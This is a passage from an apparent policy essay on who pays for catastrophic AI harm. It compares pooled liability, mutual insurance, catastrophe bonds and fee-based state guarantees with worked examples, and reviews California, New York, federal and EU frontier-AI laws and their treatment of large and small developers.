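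The rule caps what a company must hold for third-party claims from one launch at $500 million, or less if the world's insurers do not offer that much at a reasonable price, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the law. The government may pay claims above the required cover, up to $1.5 billion in 1988 dollars, as Satellite Today's *Launch Indemnification Extended Another Five Years* (2004) explains. That is roughly $4 billion today. SpaceNews reports that Congress has extended this arrangement to September 2028. But victims cannot count on the money, because the president would have to send Congress a compensation plan and Congress has no legal obligation to accept it, according to Ground Based Space Matters, a blog on space law.

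Applied to AI, the basic rule would require a developer to have $500 billion of cover before releasing a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $500 billion disaster, because that chance is 10,000 times the FAA's threshold. A $500 million ceiling would reduce the required cover to 0.1 percent of the harm. Officials would also struggle to estimate the loss. For a rocket, they can work out where debris might fall and how many people live there, but even then, *US Commercial Launches of Space Nuclear Systems* (2025) reports that Congress's audit agency has found the FAA's method outdated at times.

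### Terrorism insurance

Under the terms Congress set in 2019 for the terrorism programme, an insurer pays all claims up to 20% of the premiums it collected the year before for the types of insurance in the programme. The government pays 80% of claims above that amount, and the programme doesn't cover losses beyond $100 billion a year. If an insurer collected $1 billion in premiums and faces $700 million in claims, it pays the first $200 million and a fifth of the remaining $500 million, for a total of $300 million. The government pays the other $400 million, and can recover some of its money later through a surcharge on insurance policies.

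Congress has made private insurers carry more of this risk over time. The share of premiums they must pay out before the government helps rose from 7% in 2003 to 20% in 2007. The programme is less useful as a guide to encouraging caution, because it supports the victims' insurers, and terrorists do not care what happens to those insurers' premiums. An AI developer would care about its insurer's premiums, and a state guarantee for its liability could make it less careful.

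*Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) combines features of these schemes. It proposes compulsory private insurance for frontier developers, an industry-run pool for recurring smaller losses, and federal support for insurers against the largest losses. The nuclear scheme instead uses its pool to pay for large accidents before anyone asks Congress for help.

### One disaster and five developers

Suppose five companies develop frontier AI in the United States. One of them causes $300 billion of harm in a disaster but can pay only $50 billion, leaving $250 billion unpaid. It could have cut the chance of this disaster from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000 by spending $100 million on a safeguard. The safeguard would have reduced expected harm by $300 million but the developer's expected payment by only $50 million, so the developer didn't buy it. The AI proposals differ in how much of the $250 billion they would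 cover and in whether they would have led the developer to buy the safeguard.

### Making rivals pay

In *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, Friedman (2025) proposes shared residual liability, which would make the other four developers pay the $250 billion. He modelled it on American state funds that make solvent insurers cover the claims owed by one that has failed. Riskier developers would pay more, which Friedman compares to deposit insurance, for which a federal agency charges banks partly according to their risk.

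The table shows what might happen if the four rivals had different amounts of money and different shares of the bill.

| | Can pay | Share of the bill | Owes | Pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival A | $200 billion | 40% | $100 billion | $100 billion |
| Rival B | $100 billion | 30% | $75 billion | $75 billion |
| Rival C | $30 billion | 20% | $50 billion | $30 billion |
| Rival D | $5 billion | 10% | $25 billion | $5 billion |

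The rivals pay $210 billion, so victims collect $260 billion of the $300 billion they lost. But C and D go bankrupt because of a disaster they did not cause. If the law also made A and B cover the $40 billion that C and D could not pay, victims would recover everything. The nuclear scheme avoids such bankruptcies by capping each owner's payments and spreading them over several years, but victims receive less as a result.

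A developer that caused the disaster would still lose only its own $50 billion, so the safeguard is still worth only $50 million to it. But its rivals would now save $210 million on average if it adopted the safeguard. They could offer to share the $100 million cost, or refuse to work with the developer until it complied. Friedman expects developers to agree to certain safety practices and outside audits. He also expects them to share tools for detecting and limiting dangerous behaviour by AI models, because a tool that made a rival safer would save every developer money.

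The responsible developer's incentive to prevent harm depends on when its rivals have to start paying. Friedman thinks the neatest rule is that they pay nothing until that developer has run out of money, which leaves it with as much to lose as before. If rivals instead had to pay everything above $20 billion, the safeguard would be worth only $20 million to the developer, creating the moral hazard that critics of the idea fear.

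Friedman hesitates to insist on bankruptcy, though, because the failing company might be close to an important safety discovery, or its staff and models might end up with a less scrupulous owner or a foreign competitor. The law could instead set a fixed amount at which rivals begin to pay, or let an official decide when they do. He would then make the developer repay its rivals over time and might deny it government grants. Repayment would restore much of the developer's reason to be careful, if it survived long enough to repay.

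Friedman suggests dividing the bill according to risk, measured by computing power, model size and AI revenue. A weakness of this formula is that a developer could reduce its share by staying small but not by testing its models more thoroughly. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, criticises a similar approach in nuclear power, where the government once charged each plant a fee based on its maximum output, so an operator could reduce the fee only by building a smaller plant. Friedman's formula could include test results, but then someone would have to judge the tests.

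### A mutual insurer

In September 2026, Dattani and his colleagues Trout and Rune Kvist proposed a mutual insurer that would put its members' own money at stake. It would enforce safety standards, pay for research that all members could use, and review accidents. The three argue that most lawsuits end in a settlement drafted by lawyers, without an expert investigation of what went wrong.

In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist describe an old precedent, the fire insurance mutual that Benjamin Franklin founded in Philadelphia in 1752, when the city's wooden houses often burned down. The mutual encouraged people to build in brick, taught them how to prevent fires and helped improve the firefighters' equipment. A brick house also protected the neighbours, and an insurer that covered many houses in a street had more reason than any one owner to care about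 that protection. Trout, Dattani and Kvist all have a financial interest in AI insurance.

If the mutual's limit were $20 billion, the most that Trout thought commercial insurers could offer, victims in the example would collect $70 billion. The safeguard would save the insurer $20 million on average, which it could pass on as a discount. That discount and the $50 million the developer would save directly add up to $70 million, less than the safeguard's $100 million cost.

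The mutual could require the safeguard, but its members would have no financial reason to vote for it, because it would cost them $100 million and save them only $20 million. If Friedman's rule also applied, they would save far more, because every dollar of unpaid harm would fall on them. Friedman expects developers to form mutuals to protect themselves against residual liability, as many of the largest American law firms have done to insure one another. He suggests offering basic cover to firms that meet minimum standards and more cover to those that exceed them. The two proposals therefore work better together than alone.

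### Investors and catastrophe bonds

Writing in AI Frontiers in January 2026, Reti and Weil proposed catastrophe bonds for AI, which would bring in money from outside the industry. Investors would put cash into a separate fund and lose some or all of it if a disaster met the conditions in the contract.

Reti and Weil calculate that the developer would pay 10% to 14% of the fund each year. They guess that investors would lose 2% of the fund in an average year, and add four to six times that amount because investors demand more for risks they cannot model well. Part of the payment would be a surcharge based on a "Catastrophic Risk Index", an independent score of the developer's safety practices. The index does not exist yet, but its designers could draw on the work of organisations that already test AI models.

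In the example, the fund adds little to what victims collect. The initial fund of up to $500 million for the whole industry would raise their total from $50 billion to at most $50.5 billion, and a $5 billion fund would raise it to $55 billion. The fund does more to encourage care. The safeguard reduces investors' expected loss by 0.1% of the fund, and because the yearly payment is five to seven times the expected loss, the payment falls by 0.5% to 0.7% of the fund. With a $5 billion fund, the developer would save $25 million to $35 million a year, compared with a $5 million discount from an insurer that charged only the expected loss. These savings could justify the safeguard if it lasted several years. But the developer saves nothing unless the index score reflects the safeguard and investors believe the score.

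The contract also has to define a catastrophe. If the fund waits for a court to award damages, it will probably pay the right claims, but victims may wait years. It could pay much faster if a measurable event triggered payment, such as an AI system gaining access to resources above some limit, but that event might do no harm, and a real disaster might not involve it. Reti and Weil suggest that the money could go into a protected account after a measurable event and stay there until a court decides who is liable. The fund could instead pay when AI losses across the industry pass a set total, which would avoid disputes about whose model was responsible. But this would weaken the incentive to be careful, because every developer would share the cost of one developer's mistake.

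### A state guarantee with a fee

Trout's 2024 plan for uninsurable risks would have the government promise to pay for harm and charge developers for the promise. Anyone training a model above a certain size would have to buy this guarantee separately for each training run. If the fee equalled the expected harm that the developer could not pay for, the developer in the example would owe $500 million without the safeguard and $250 million with it. The safeguard would then save the developer $250 million in fees and $50 million directly, so it would be worth $300 million to the developer, the same as its value to society.

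The government can set the right fee only if it knows the probability of a disaster. Trout proposes surveying experts, including the developers, every year with a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an estimate and predicts what the others will answer. Experts earn a bonus if their answer turns out to be more common than the group predicted. For example, if experts predict that 10% of the group will put the risk at 1 in 1,000, but 25% do, those 25% earn a bonus. Someone who sincerely holds a view has some reason to think it is more common than others realise, so honesty is usually the best strategy if most other people are honest too.

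Developers would still want to understate the risk to reduce their fees. Trout would therefore ignore a developer's answers when calculating that developer's own fee, and make sure that most of the experts had no stake in the result. He prefers these fees to Weil's damages for near misses because developers would know the fee before training, whereas jury awards are so hard to predict that a company might rather spend money on lawyers than on safety.

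The fee could easily repeat the mistake Trout found in nuclear power. He recommends basing it on the computing power used in training, adjusted for the efficiency of the algorithms, and his sample question is how likely a disaster is for a model of a given size. If the fee is the same for every model of that size, the safeguard doesn't lower the developer's fee, although the fee may still discourage some training runs. To reward the safeguard, the experts would have to assess each developer separately, which would require knowing a good deal about its work.

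Trout would spend the fees on AI programmes, including safety research, rather than save them in a disaster fund. Developers would choose research projects to support, and the government would add money under a formula that favours projects with many backers. If developers contribute c₁, c₂ and so on, the project's total budget is (√c₁ + √c₂ + …)². A project that receives $1 million from each of five developers would therefore get $25 million, including $20 million from the government, while one that receives $5 million from a single developer would get no government money.

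The table compares the four proposals, using the smaller bond fund.

| | Victims collect | Most the safeguard is worth to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| No arrangement | $50 billion | $50 million |
| Shared residual liability | $260 billion | $50 million, and $210 million to its rivals |
| Mutual with $20 billion of cover | $70 billion | $70 million |
| Catastrophe bonds of $500 million | $50.5 billion | about $53 million |
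| State guarantee with a fee | $300 billion | $300 million |

The state guarantee works best but requires the most knowledge, since an error in the fee would affect every developer. If experts estimated the risk at a tenth of its true level, the safeguard would save the developer only $75 million, and the developer would again do without it.

### Expecting a rescue

Trout uses the term charity hazard for the carelessness that comes from expecting government help. He argues that governments cannot credibly promise to withhold aid after a major disaster or to let a vital industry collapse, so taxpayers already bear some of the risk without being paid for it. On this view, an official guarantee with a fee only adds a charge for help that would come anyway.

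Compensating victims and rescuing the company affect a developer's care differently. If the government pays victims the $250 billion that the developer cannot, the developer's shareholders still lose everything, so they have as much reason as before to prevent the disaster. But if they think there is an even chance that the government will save the company and their shares, the safeguard is worth only $25 million to them. A government that wants developers to be careful should therefore compensate the victims and let the shareholders lose their investment, even if it keeps the company's researchers and computers working under a new owner.

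The prospect of a government rescue weakens Friedman's proposal more than the others. His reasons for keeping a valuable developer in business are also reasons for a government to rescue it, and a law that could bankrupt several developers at once would make a rescue more likely. Developers who expected a rescue would have less to fear from their rivals' mistakes and less reason to monitor those rivals. Catastrophe bonds avoid part of this problem because investors have already paid in the money, and rescuing the developer would not return it to them.

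### Rivals who share a bill

All of these plans except the bonds rely partly on competitors working together or telling the truth about one another. Nuclear operators can do this fairly easily, since many sell electricity in different regions, but AI developers compete for the same customers. If they met regularly to discuss safety, they could also agree to raise prices or delay a release for commercial reasons. Friedman thinks courts would probably accept genuine safety agreements under competition law, but he would add an explicit exemption to remove doubt. An exemption limited to safety, with a regulator present at the meetings, would leave less room for collusion than a broad one.

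Shared liability also gives a developer's rivals a reason to hide the truth. They owe nothing unless a court finds the developer liable, so they might help it fight the victims' lawsuit or keep quiet about evidence that its model caused the harm. Friedman accepts that his plan needs effective liability law, but it could make liability harder to prove. Requiring developers to report incidents and protecting whistleblowers would help. Trout would fine developers heavily for coordinating their survey answers and reward anyone who exposed them, although five companies could coordinate without leaving much evidence.

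A careful company may object to paying for a reckless one. In the example, Rival A pays $100 billion whatever precautions it took with its own models. If A is large because customers trust it, a formula based on size makes it pay the most. The reckless Rival D might owe $25 billion but can pay only $5 billion. Friedman can reply that A would have a strong reason to stop D before a disaster, and that making A pay is better than leaving innocent victims with the loss. But A can stop D only if it has the right to inspect D's systems and some power to make D change them, and D has good commercial reasons to refuse both.

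A rich company could also avoid paying by keeping its money outside its AI subsidiary. Alphabet owns Google DeepMind, so a law that counted only DeepMind's assets would miss most of the group's wealth. Counting the whole group's assets would make Alphabet pay far more than a rival with no rich parent. This might persuade large groups to sell their AI businesses or invest in independent ones instead, which would leave less money in the pool.

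### Developers outside the pool

A pool of American companies would pay nothing if a foreign developer caused the disaster, and American courts might be unable to collect from that developer. Launch law requires foreign companies to insure when they launch from the United States. A country could similarly require any developer that sells AI services to its residents to join the pool. This would not work for a model that anyone can download, because its foreign developer may do no business in the country.

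Membership also puts companies at a disadvantage against rivals that don't belong. American launch companies compete with foreign ones whose governments promise unlimited cover. If one country charged developers for its guarantee and another offered one for free, developers might move to the second country, where they would have less reason to be careful. Countries could agree on a minimum contribution, but the nuclear precedent suggests that such agreements may raise little money. The United States belongs to a treaty under which countries help pay for one another's nuclear accidents, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission says the treaty would currently add at most about $57 million for a U.S. accident.

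### When the whole industry cannot pay

The five developers in the example can pay $385 billion between them. A $16 trillion disaster, on the scale of the coronavirus pandemic, would use up all of that money and compensate victims for about 2.4% of their losses. The industry as a whole is judgment-proof for harm above $385 billion, so the developers have no financial reason to make one another prevent harm beyond that amount.

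The pool might also shrink just when victims need it. AI Frontiers notes that a disaster bad enough to trigger the bonds would probably make AI companies' shares fall sharply. Developers that had planned to pay by selling shares would then raise much less. If each rival's ability to pay fell by half, the four would pay $167.5 billion instead of $210 billion, and three of them would go bankrupt. Catastrophe bond investors who also owned technology shares would lose money in the same crash, although they could protect themselves by betting against those shares. A fund that already holds the cash does not have this problem, but nobody has proposed one large enough.

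A government can pay for larger losses than firms or investors can. The American government spends about $7 trillion a year, so it could borrow $250 billion, but $16 trillion is more than it spends in two years. Trout concedes that no government could pay for a disaster that threatened human survival. His fee could still discourage such a risk, because the developer pays before anything happens. By the valuation used earlier, a one in a million chance of killing everyone would require a fee of $80 billion. Rival A could afford this but Rival D could not, so the fee would again let a rich company buy permission to endanger everyone. To prevent this, the government would have to refuse permission for such a risk, however much the developer could pay.

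In his other 2024 paper, Trout proposes capping what developers owe for disasters that insurers can still cover. He argues that a cap far above $200 billion would only lead developers to do less, not to take more care. If a developer's model could do $16 trillion of harm, doing less might be the better result.

### Whose wealth still matters

If the law makes solvent developers pay what insolvent ones cannot, victims can collect up to $385 billion, whichever of the five developers causes the disaster. If Rival A causes $300 billion of harm, it pays $200 billion and the others pay the remaining $100 billion. If Rival D causes the same harm, it pays $5 billion and the others pay $295 billion. A rich developer can then no longer argue that it may take more risk because it can compensate its victims, since a poor developer's victims would receive just as much.

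The difference in wealth now matters to the other developers instead, because they have almost three times as much to lose from a disaster caused by D as from the same disaster caused by A. They would probably demand that D buy more insurance or post a bond, and they might try to keep D out of the industry. That would amount to an asset minimum set by D's competitors, who would profit from D's absence. A regulator should therefore decide who may join the pool and on what terms, for the same reason that newcomers need a way to appeal when a mutual insurer refuses to cover them.

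Pooling also leaves D with only $5 billion to lose, so D will still take too little care unless its rivals, an insurer or the state can monitor it and make it change. The nuclear industry has never relied on its pool to keep operators careful. Heyes pointed out that once the law shields operators from most of the cost of an accident, federal regulators have to stop them from skimping on safety. An AI pool would need to limit the risk that each member may run, and since every member's victims could draw on the same money, differences in wealth would not justify different limits.

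## How AI laws treat large and small developers

AI laws already impose more duties or larger fines on rich developers than on poor ones, without letting the rich take more risk. California, New York and the European Union all do this in some form, and the main AI safety bill before Congress would too. Lawmakers use a company's revenue or spending to decide how closely to supervise it, and have shown little interest in whether it could pay its victims.

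### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to frontier developers, which it defines as anyone who has trained or started to train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

| | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers only |
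|---|---|---|
| When releasing a model | Publish its release date, intended uses and restrictions | Publish summaries of risk assessments and say how far outsiders took part |
| Safety plan | No duty | Write one, publish it and follow it |
| Models used inside the company | No duty | Send the state summaries of risk assessments, normally every three months |
| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days | Same duty |
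| Staff who report dangers | No retaliation | Also provide an anonymous channel |
| Civil penalty for not publishing or reporting | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

Suppose the $2 billion developer in the opening example has $300 million in annual revenue and the $200 billion developer has $60 billion. Each company's model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing the $500 billion disaster. Under this law, the larger company must explain how it assesses such dangers and publish a summary of its findings. The smaller one has to publish only basic facts, such as the languages its model supports and the model's intended uses. It must also report a serious incident, but the law does not let the state fine it if it fails to do so.

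Neither company has to keep its risk below a particular level. A large developer chooses its own risk thresholds, and the state can penalise it for ignoring its safety plan but not for writing a lenient one. The law also leaves existing negligence rules in place and, as Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* notes, adds no new liability for harm a model causes after release. The law therefore doesn't give the smaller developer permission to be more dangerous, but the smaller developer is more likely to avoid the consequences if it is.

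New York originally counted a developer as large if it had spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train frontier models, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments on March 27, 2026, and the amended law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). It uses California's $500 million revenue test instead. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendments also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

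A start-up that had spent $150 million on computing and earned $30 million would have been large under the old test but is small under the new one. Having few paying customers does not make the company's model less dangerous.

The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is stricter than California's law in some ways. Developers have 72 hours to report a serious incident. Large developers must also file a statement with the state's Department of Financial Services every two years, name their main owners and pay a share of the cost of supervision. The department also regulates New York's insurers, so it would be well placed to ask developers what insurance they hold. The Act doesn't require the department to ask this, but lets it decide what else the statement must contain.

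### Three tiers in the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in Congress on July 23, 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House referred it to two committees the same day. The bill would create three tiers of developers, all limited to those that have used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model.

| Tier | Finances over the previous 36 months | Main duties added |
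|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No test | Publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety plan, register, and pay for a yearly audit |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed auditor for continuing assessment |

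Under a U.S. House of Representatives bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a developer would reach a higher tier only if it met both a revenue test and a spending test. A laboratory that had spent $12 billion on a dangerous model but had not yet sold anything would stay in the lowest tier. Officials could raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them, so if dangerous models became cheaper to train, Congress would have to change the law to cover them.

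Unlike the two state laws, the bill defines an acceptable level of risk. A developer's safeguards are adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. This definition does not depend on the developer's wealth and is close to the equal limit described at the start. But only very large developers must have an auditor apply it.

The definition may also accept too much risk. In the earlier illustration, the $2 billion developer spent $32 million on care and left an expected harm of about $7.9 billion. If its model brought $10 billion in benefits, its safeguards would be adequate under the definition because the benefits would outweigh the risk. But spending another $468 million on care would have cut the expected harm to $500 million. Britain's HSE would insist on that spending, because the cost is far smaller than the reduction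 in risk.

The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict any developer's work on a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, regardless of the developer's size, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). An order would last up to 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after making a new finding. A developer that ignored an order could have to pay $10 million a day for each violation. However, officials would be less likely to hear of the danger in time if the developer had no safety plan and no auditor.

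The bill would also stop states from adding their own rules on safety reports, audits and incident reporting for frontier models. Its sponsors aim this provision at the laws of California, New York and Illinois. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that House committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17.

### Relief for small firms in Europe

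The European Union's 2024 AI Act depends less on a developer's wealth. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. The European Commission can also designate a model that used less computing if it is just as capable. The developer of any such model must test it, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents, regardless of revenue. The Act's preamble calls for simpler ways for small firms to comply but does not exempt them.

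Small firms get more relief elsewhere in the Act. Those that make high-risk AI products, such as software for screening job applicants, can use a simplified form for their technical documents and pay lower certification fees. The maximum fine for many violations is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but for small and medium-sized firms it is whichever is lower. A firm with a turnover of €20 million would face at most €600,000. The lower limit does not apply to the separate fines for developers of general-purpose models, although the Commission must keep those fines proportionate.

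A small developer of a systemic-risk model in Europe is exempt from far fewer requirements than one in California. But the AI Act doesn't require developers of any size to carry insurance. It does require the private bodies that certify high-risk products to carry it, unless their government accepts the liability.

### The case for sparing small developers

Safety rules cost small companies a larger share of their revenue. If the testers, lawyers and auditors needed for a safety plan cost $20 million a year, that would be 0.03% of the larger developer's $60 billion revenue but almost 7% of the smaller one's $300 million. Some small companies might give up, which would leave the largest with less competition. Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, said the act would cover a handful of companies and "not the startups and innovators driving America's AI ecosystem",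 according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte.

The amount of computing used in training is a practical sign of danger, because models trained with more computing tend to be more capable and a developer knows roughly how much it will use before it starts. Tests for dangerous abilities come later, and their results are easier to dispute. California requires its Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions in its AI law every year, favouring simple ones that developers can apply in advance and outsiders can verify.

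Revenue is a weaker sign of how much harm a model could do. A company with high revenue usually has more users, so a fault in its model could hurt more people. But a terrorist who wants help designing a virus needs only one copy of a model, and a developer with no revenue could supply it. California's legislators wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", but a small company can be at the frontier if investors pay for its computing. The legislators also accepted that smaller companies' models might pose catastrophic risks in future and require another law.

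The main objection to these laws is that a revenue threshold removes public scrutiny from the companies least able to pay for harm. In Shavell's model, these companies also take the least care, because the threat of damages influences them least.

Applying the full rules to small developers could make a disaster less likely, though it would not by itself give their victims any more money. A government worried about the cost of compliance could help pay it. California's law includes a plan for a public computing cluster, CalCompute, partly to widen access to computing, though work on it depends on funding from the legislature. A state could similarly pay for a small developer's safety tests, so that dangerous models are still examined and competition is protected.

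A rich group can't avoid either state's threshold by putting its AI work in a small subsidiary, because both states count the revenue of affiliates. But it could still license or sell the model to an unrelated company with little revenue. Under a better threshold, anyone who controlled a sufficiently dangerous model would have the same safety duties, whatever their revenue.

### Cheap models that anyone can download

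Compute thresholds can miss open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its V3 model. The final training run cost about $5.6 million, not counting earlier research, according to its technical report. By a standard estimate, the run took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a thirtieth of the American threshold and a third of the European one. V3 was not necessarily dangerous, but it showed that a company could train a very capable model far below both thresholds.

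Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, can make a cheap model capable. New York's original text covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in computing. The amended Act dropped that provision, so it doesn't cover a $6 million distilled model unless the model's training used more than 10²⁶ operations. A small firm that downloads another developer's frontier model and removes the safeguards would probably not be covered either, because both state laws define a frontier developer by the computing that the developer itself has used, and removing safeguards takes very little computing.

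European law does slightly better because the Commission can act on a model's capabilities. The AI Act excuses developers of open-source models from some paperwork unless the model poses a systemic risk. The FRONTIER Act treats publishing a model's weights as a change that can require a new risk assessment, but only for models above its computing threshold.

Two model bills from the Future of Life Institute differ in which developers they cover. The strict liability bill applies to a company that has carried out a training run above 10²⁶ operations and also controls a model capable of catastrophe. *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (Tsalidis) proposes a companion bill that applies to a company that meets either condition. A company that has never carried out a training run that large, but controls a model that could kill people or disrupt critical infrastructure, would fall under only the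 companion bill.

The strict liability bill might still make the developer of the stronger model liable. It covers every frontier developer in a model's "chain of development", including developers whose models others distilled. If a foreign company secretly trained its model on the outputs of an American company's model, victims could argue that the American company was part of the chain, especially if it was the only defendant with money. The American company would reply that its contribution was too remote, which is a defence under the bill.

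### Developers beyond the reach of the courts

A state can more easily write a law that applies to foreign developers than collect money from them. The RAISE Act covers frontier models that operate even partly in New York, wherever the developer is based. But a $1 million penalty has little effect on a company with no office, bank account or customers in the United States.

Legislators have tried to make foreign AI developers easier to sue. The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill reproduced on Congress.wiki, would require foreign AI providers to register an agent in the United States and create a public register of them. An agent can receive court papers but doesn't have to pay damages. The European AI Act similarly requires developers of general-purpose models based outside the EU to appoint a representative there, except for open-source models that pose no systemic risk.

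Tsalidis's companion bill goes further and makes distributors and deployers share liability for a defective model if they helped cause the harm. An American cloud company that hosted a foreign model might then have to pay for damage that the developer would never pay for. The company would have a reason to test the model first, or to refuse to host it. The host's ability to pay would then matter instead of the developer's, and the host may be far richer.

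A revenue threshold, an equal limit on risk and compulsory insurance would all do little about a criminal who downloads a foreign developer's model weights and runs the model at home. The developer has no assets that the courts can reach, the criminal probably has few, and there may be no host or distributor to sue. Governments would have to rely more on agreements with other countries and on defences against the attack itself.

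### Shields from liability

Several states considered protecting developers from lawsuits if they met safety standards. California's SB 813 would have shielded developers from liability if they met the standards of a private organisation accredited by the attorney general. The bill failed in the 2026 session, according to Weil. Connecticut passed a milder version that spring. Its consumer-protection department may approve up to five private verifiers in a multi-year pilot, and their certificates will help companies in court without protecting them completely. Virginia has asked a commission to study the idea.

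A full liability shield benefits rich developers most. Suppose each developer in the opening example would be liable for the $500 billion disaster without the shield. At a 1 in 1,000 risk, the shield would save the $200 billion developer $200 million on average and the $2 billion developer $2 million. If certification cost $10 million and the developers faced no other risk, only the richer one would apply. The state would then have removed liability from the developer that could have paid victims the most.

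This could still be a good bargain if the standards were strict enough. A developer that had to spend $500 million on care to earn the shield would be safer than one that spent $316 million under strict liability. But Weil objects that a shield gives a developer a reason to do only what the certificate requires, because it would no longer gain from finding a cheap precaution that the standards had missed. He also thinks that auditors paid by developers will tend to be lenient.

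An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would protect developers from lawsuits over "critical harms", which include the death or serious injury of 100 or more people and property damage of at least $1 billion. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) reported in April that OpenAI backed the bill. A developer would qualify if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports.

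The bill's protection would begin only when the harm is very large, so a careless developer could owe damages for a $900 million accident but nothing for a $1.1 billion one. The $200 billion developer would no longer save $200 million by taking the earlier $50 million precaution, unless a court would have considered it reckless to leave it out. The bill would change much less for the $2 billion developer, which could never have paid for most of the harm. It would narrow the gap between the two companies by reducing what the richer one's victims could recover to as little as the poorer one's victims would receive.

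OpenAI has also endorsed the FRONTIER Act's plan for independent audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. A company can accept audits and still want to limit what it owes if the auditors miss something. Even a careful audit can miss a danger, and under such a limit victims would then have no claim unless the developer had been reckless.

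### Proposals to make developers pay

The Future of Life Institute published a strict liability bill in July 2026 that would make AI developers pay for catastrophic harm without any proof of fault. The institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) argues that victims can't prove negligence when a few laboratories hold the evidence. The bill has no revenue test and no cap on damages.

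If several frontier developers contributed to a model, victims could collect the full amount from any of them. Suppose the $2 billion developer modifies the $200 billion developer's model, the modified model causes $50 billion of harm, and a court finds the smaller company 80% responsible. The victims can take all $50 billion from the larger company. It can then claim $40 billion from the smaller one, but will recover at most $2 billion. A rich developer would therefore have good reason to check who was building on its models.

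The bill also counts a parent company as a developer if it manages the AI work day to day, which makes it harder for the parent to avoid responsibility by using a subsidiary. But the bill doesn't require developers to hold any assets or insurance, even though it includes a finding that an AI catastrophe could be too large for any victim or downstream company to "absorb or insure against".

In October 2026 a House Democrat circulated a draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. The same day, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a plan for dealing with catastrophic AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

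The Trump administration also supports liability, but as an alternative to new rules. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House adviser David Sacks consider existing liability law more effective than new regulation. On October 9, after Anthropic revealed a breach, the administration's new AI task force warned developers to disclose incidents at once and remedy any harm, but did not specify the consequences for failing to do so.

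Legal experts told Eastland that existing law may be too weak for this purpose. Few precedents show how careful a developer must be, or how to divide responsibility between the developer and the business that uses its model. Even clear law would have little effect on a company that could not pay damages. An administration that relies on courts instead of rules therefore has especially strong reason to check whether developers can pay, but the policy Eastland describes does not require such a check.

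Anthropic has proposed a bill that would let the government block a model posing an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion of damage (Ghaffary, *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers*, October 19, 2026). Developers would have to test their models, publish the findings and give independent evaluators access. A company spokesperson said Anthropic had been promoting these ideas to federal and state lawmakers since June.

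The table shows how each measure treats liability and ability to pay.

| | Latest known status | Liability | Proof of ability to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in the House in July 2026 | No cap or shield in the sponsors' summary | Not mentioned in the summary |
| California SB 813 | Failed in 2026 | Would have removed it for certified developers | No requirement reported |
| Connecticut pilot | Law since spring 2026 | Certificates help developers in court | No requirement reported |
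| Illinois SB 3444 | Proposed, with OpenAI's support in April 2026 | Would limit it for the largest harms | No requirement reported |
| Future of Life Institute's bill | Model text from July 2026 | Strict and uncapped | Not required |
| Anthropic's draft | Presented to lawmakers by October 2026 | No rule reported | No requirement reported |
| Trump administration's policy | In force in October 2026 | Relies on existing law | No requirement reported |

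Weil thinks Congress could require insurance by amending the FRONTIER Act so that an insurer does the licensed auditor's job. But the bill requires licensed auditors only for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue, so an insurance rule limited to the same companies would miss those with the least money to compensate victims. The rule would work better if it applied to every developer of a sufficiently dangerous model, with the amount of cover based on the harm the model could do.

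### Product liability in Europe

Europe's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026, makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products without proof of negligence. It treats software, including AI, as a product. The previous directive, from 1985, let countries cap a manufacturer's total liability for identical items with the same defect at €70 million or more. The new one removes that option, so a company's liability can exceed the value of its assets.

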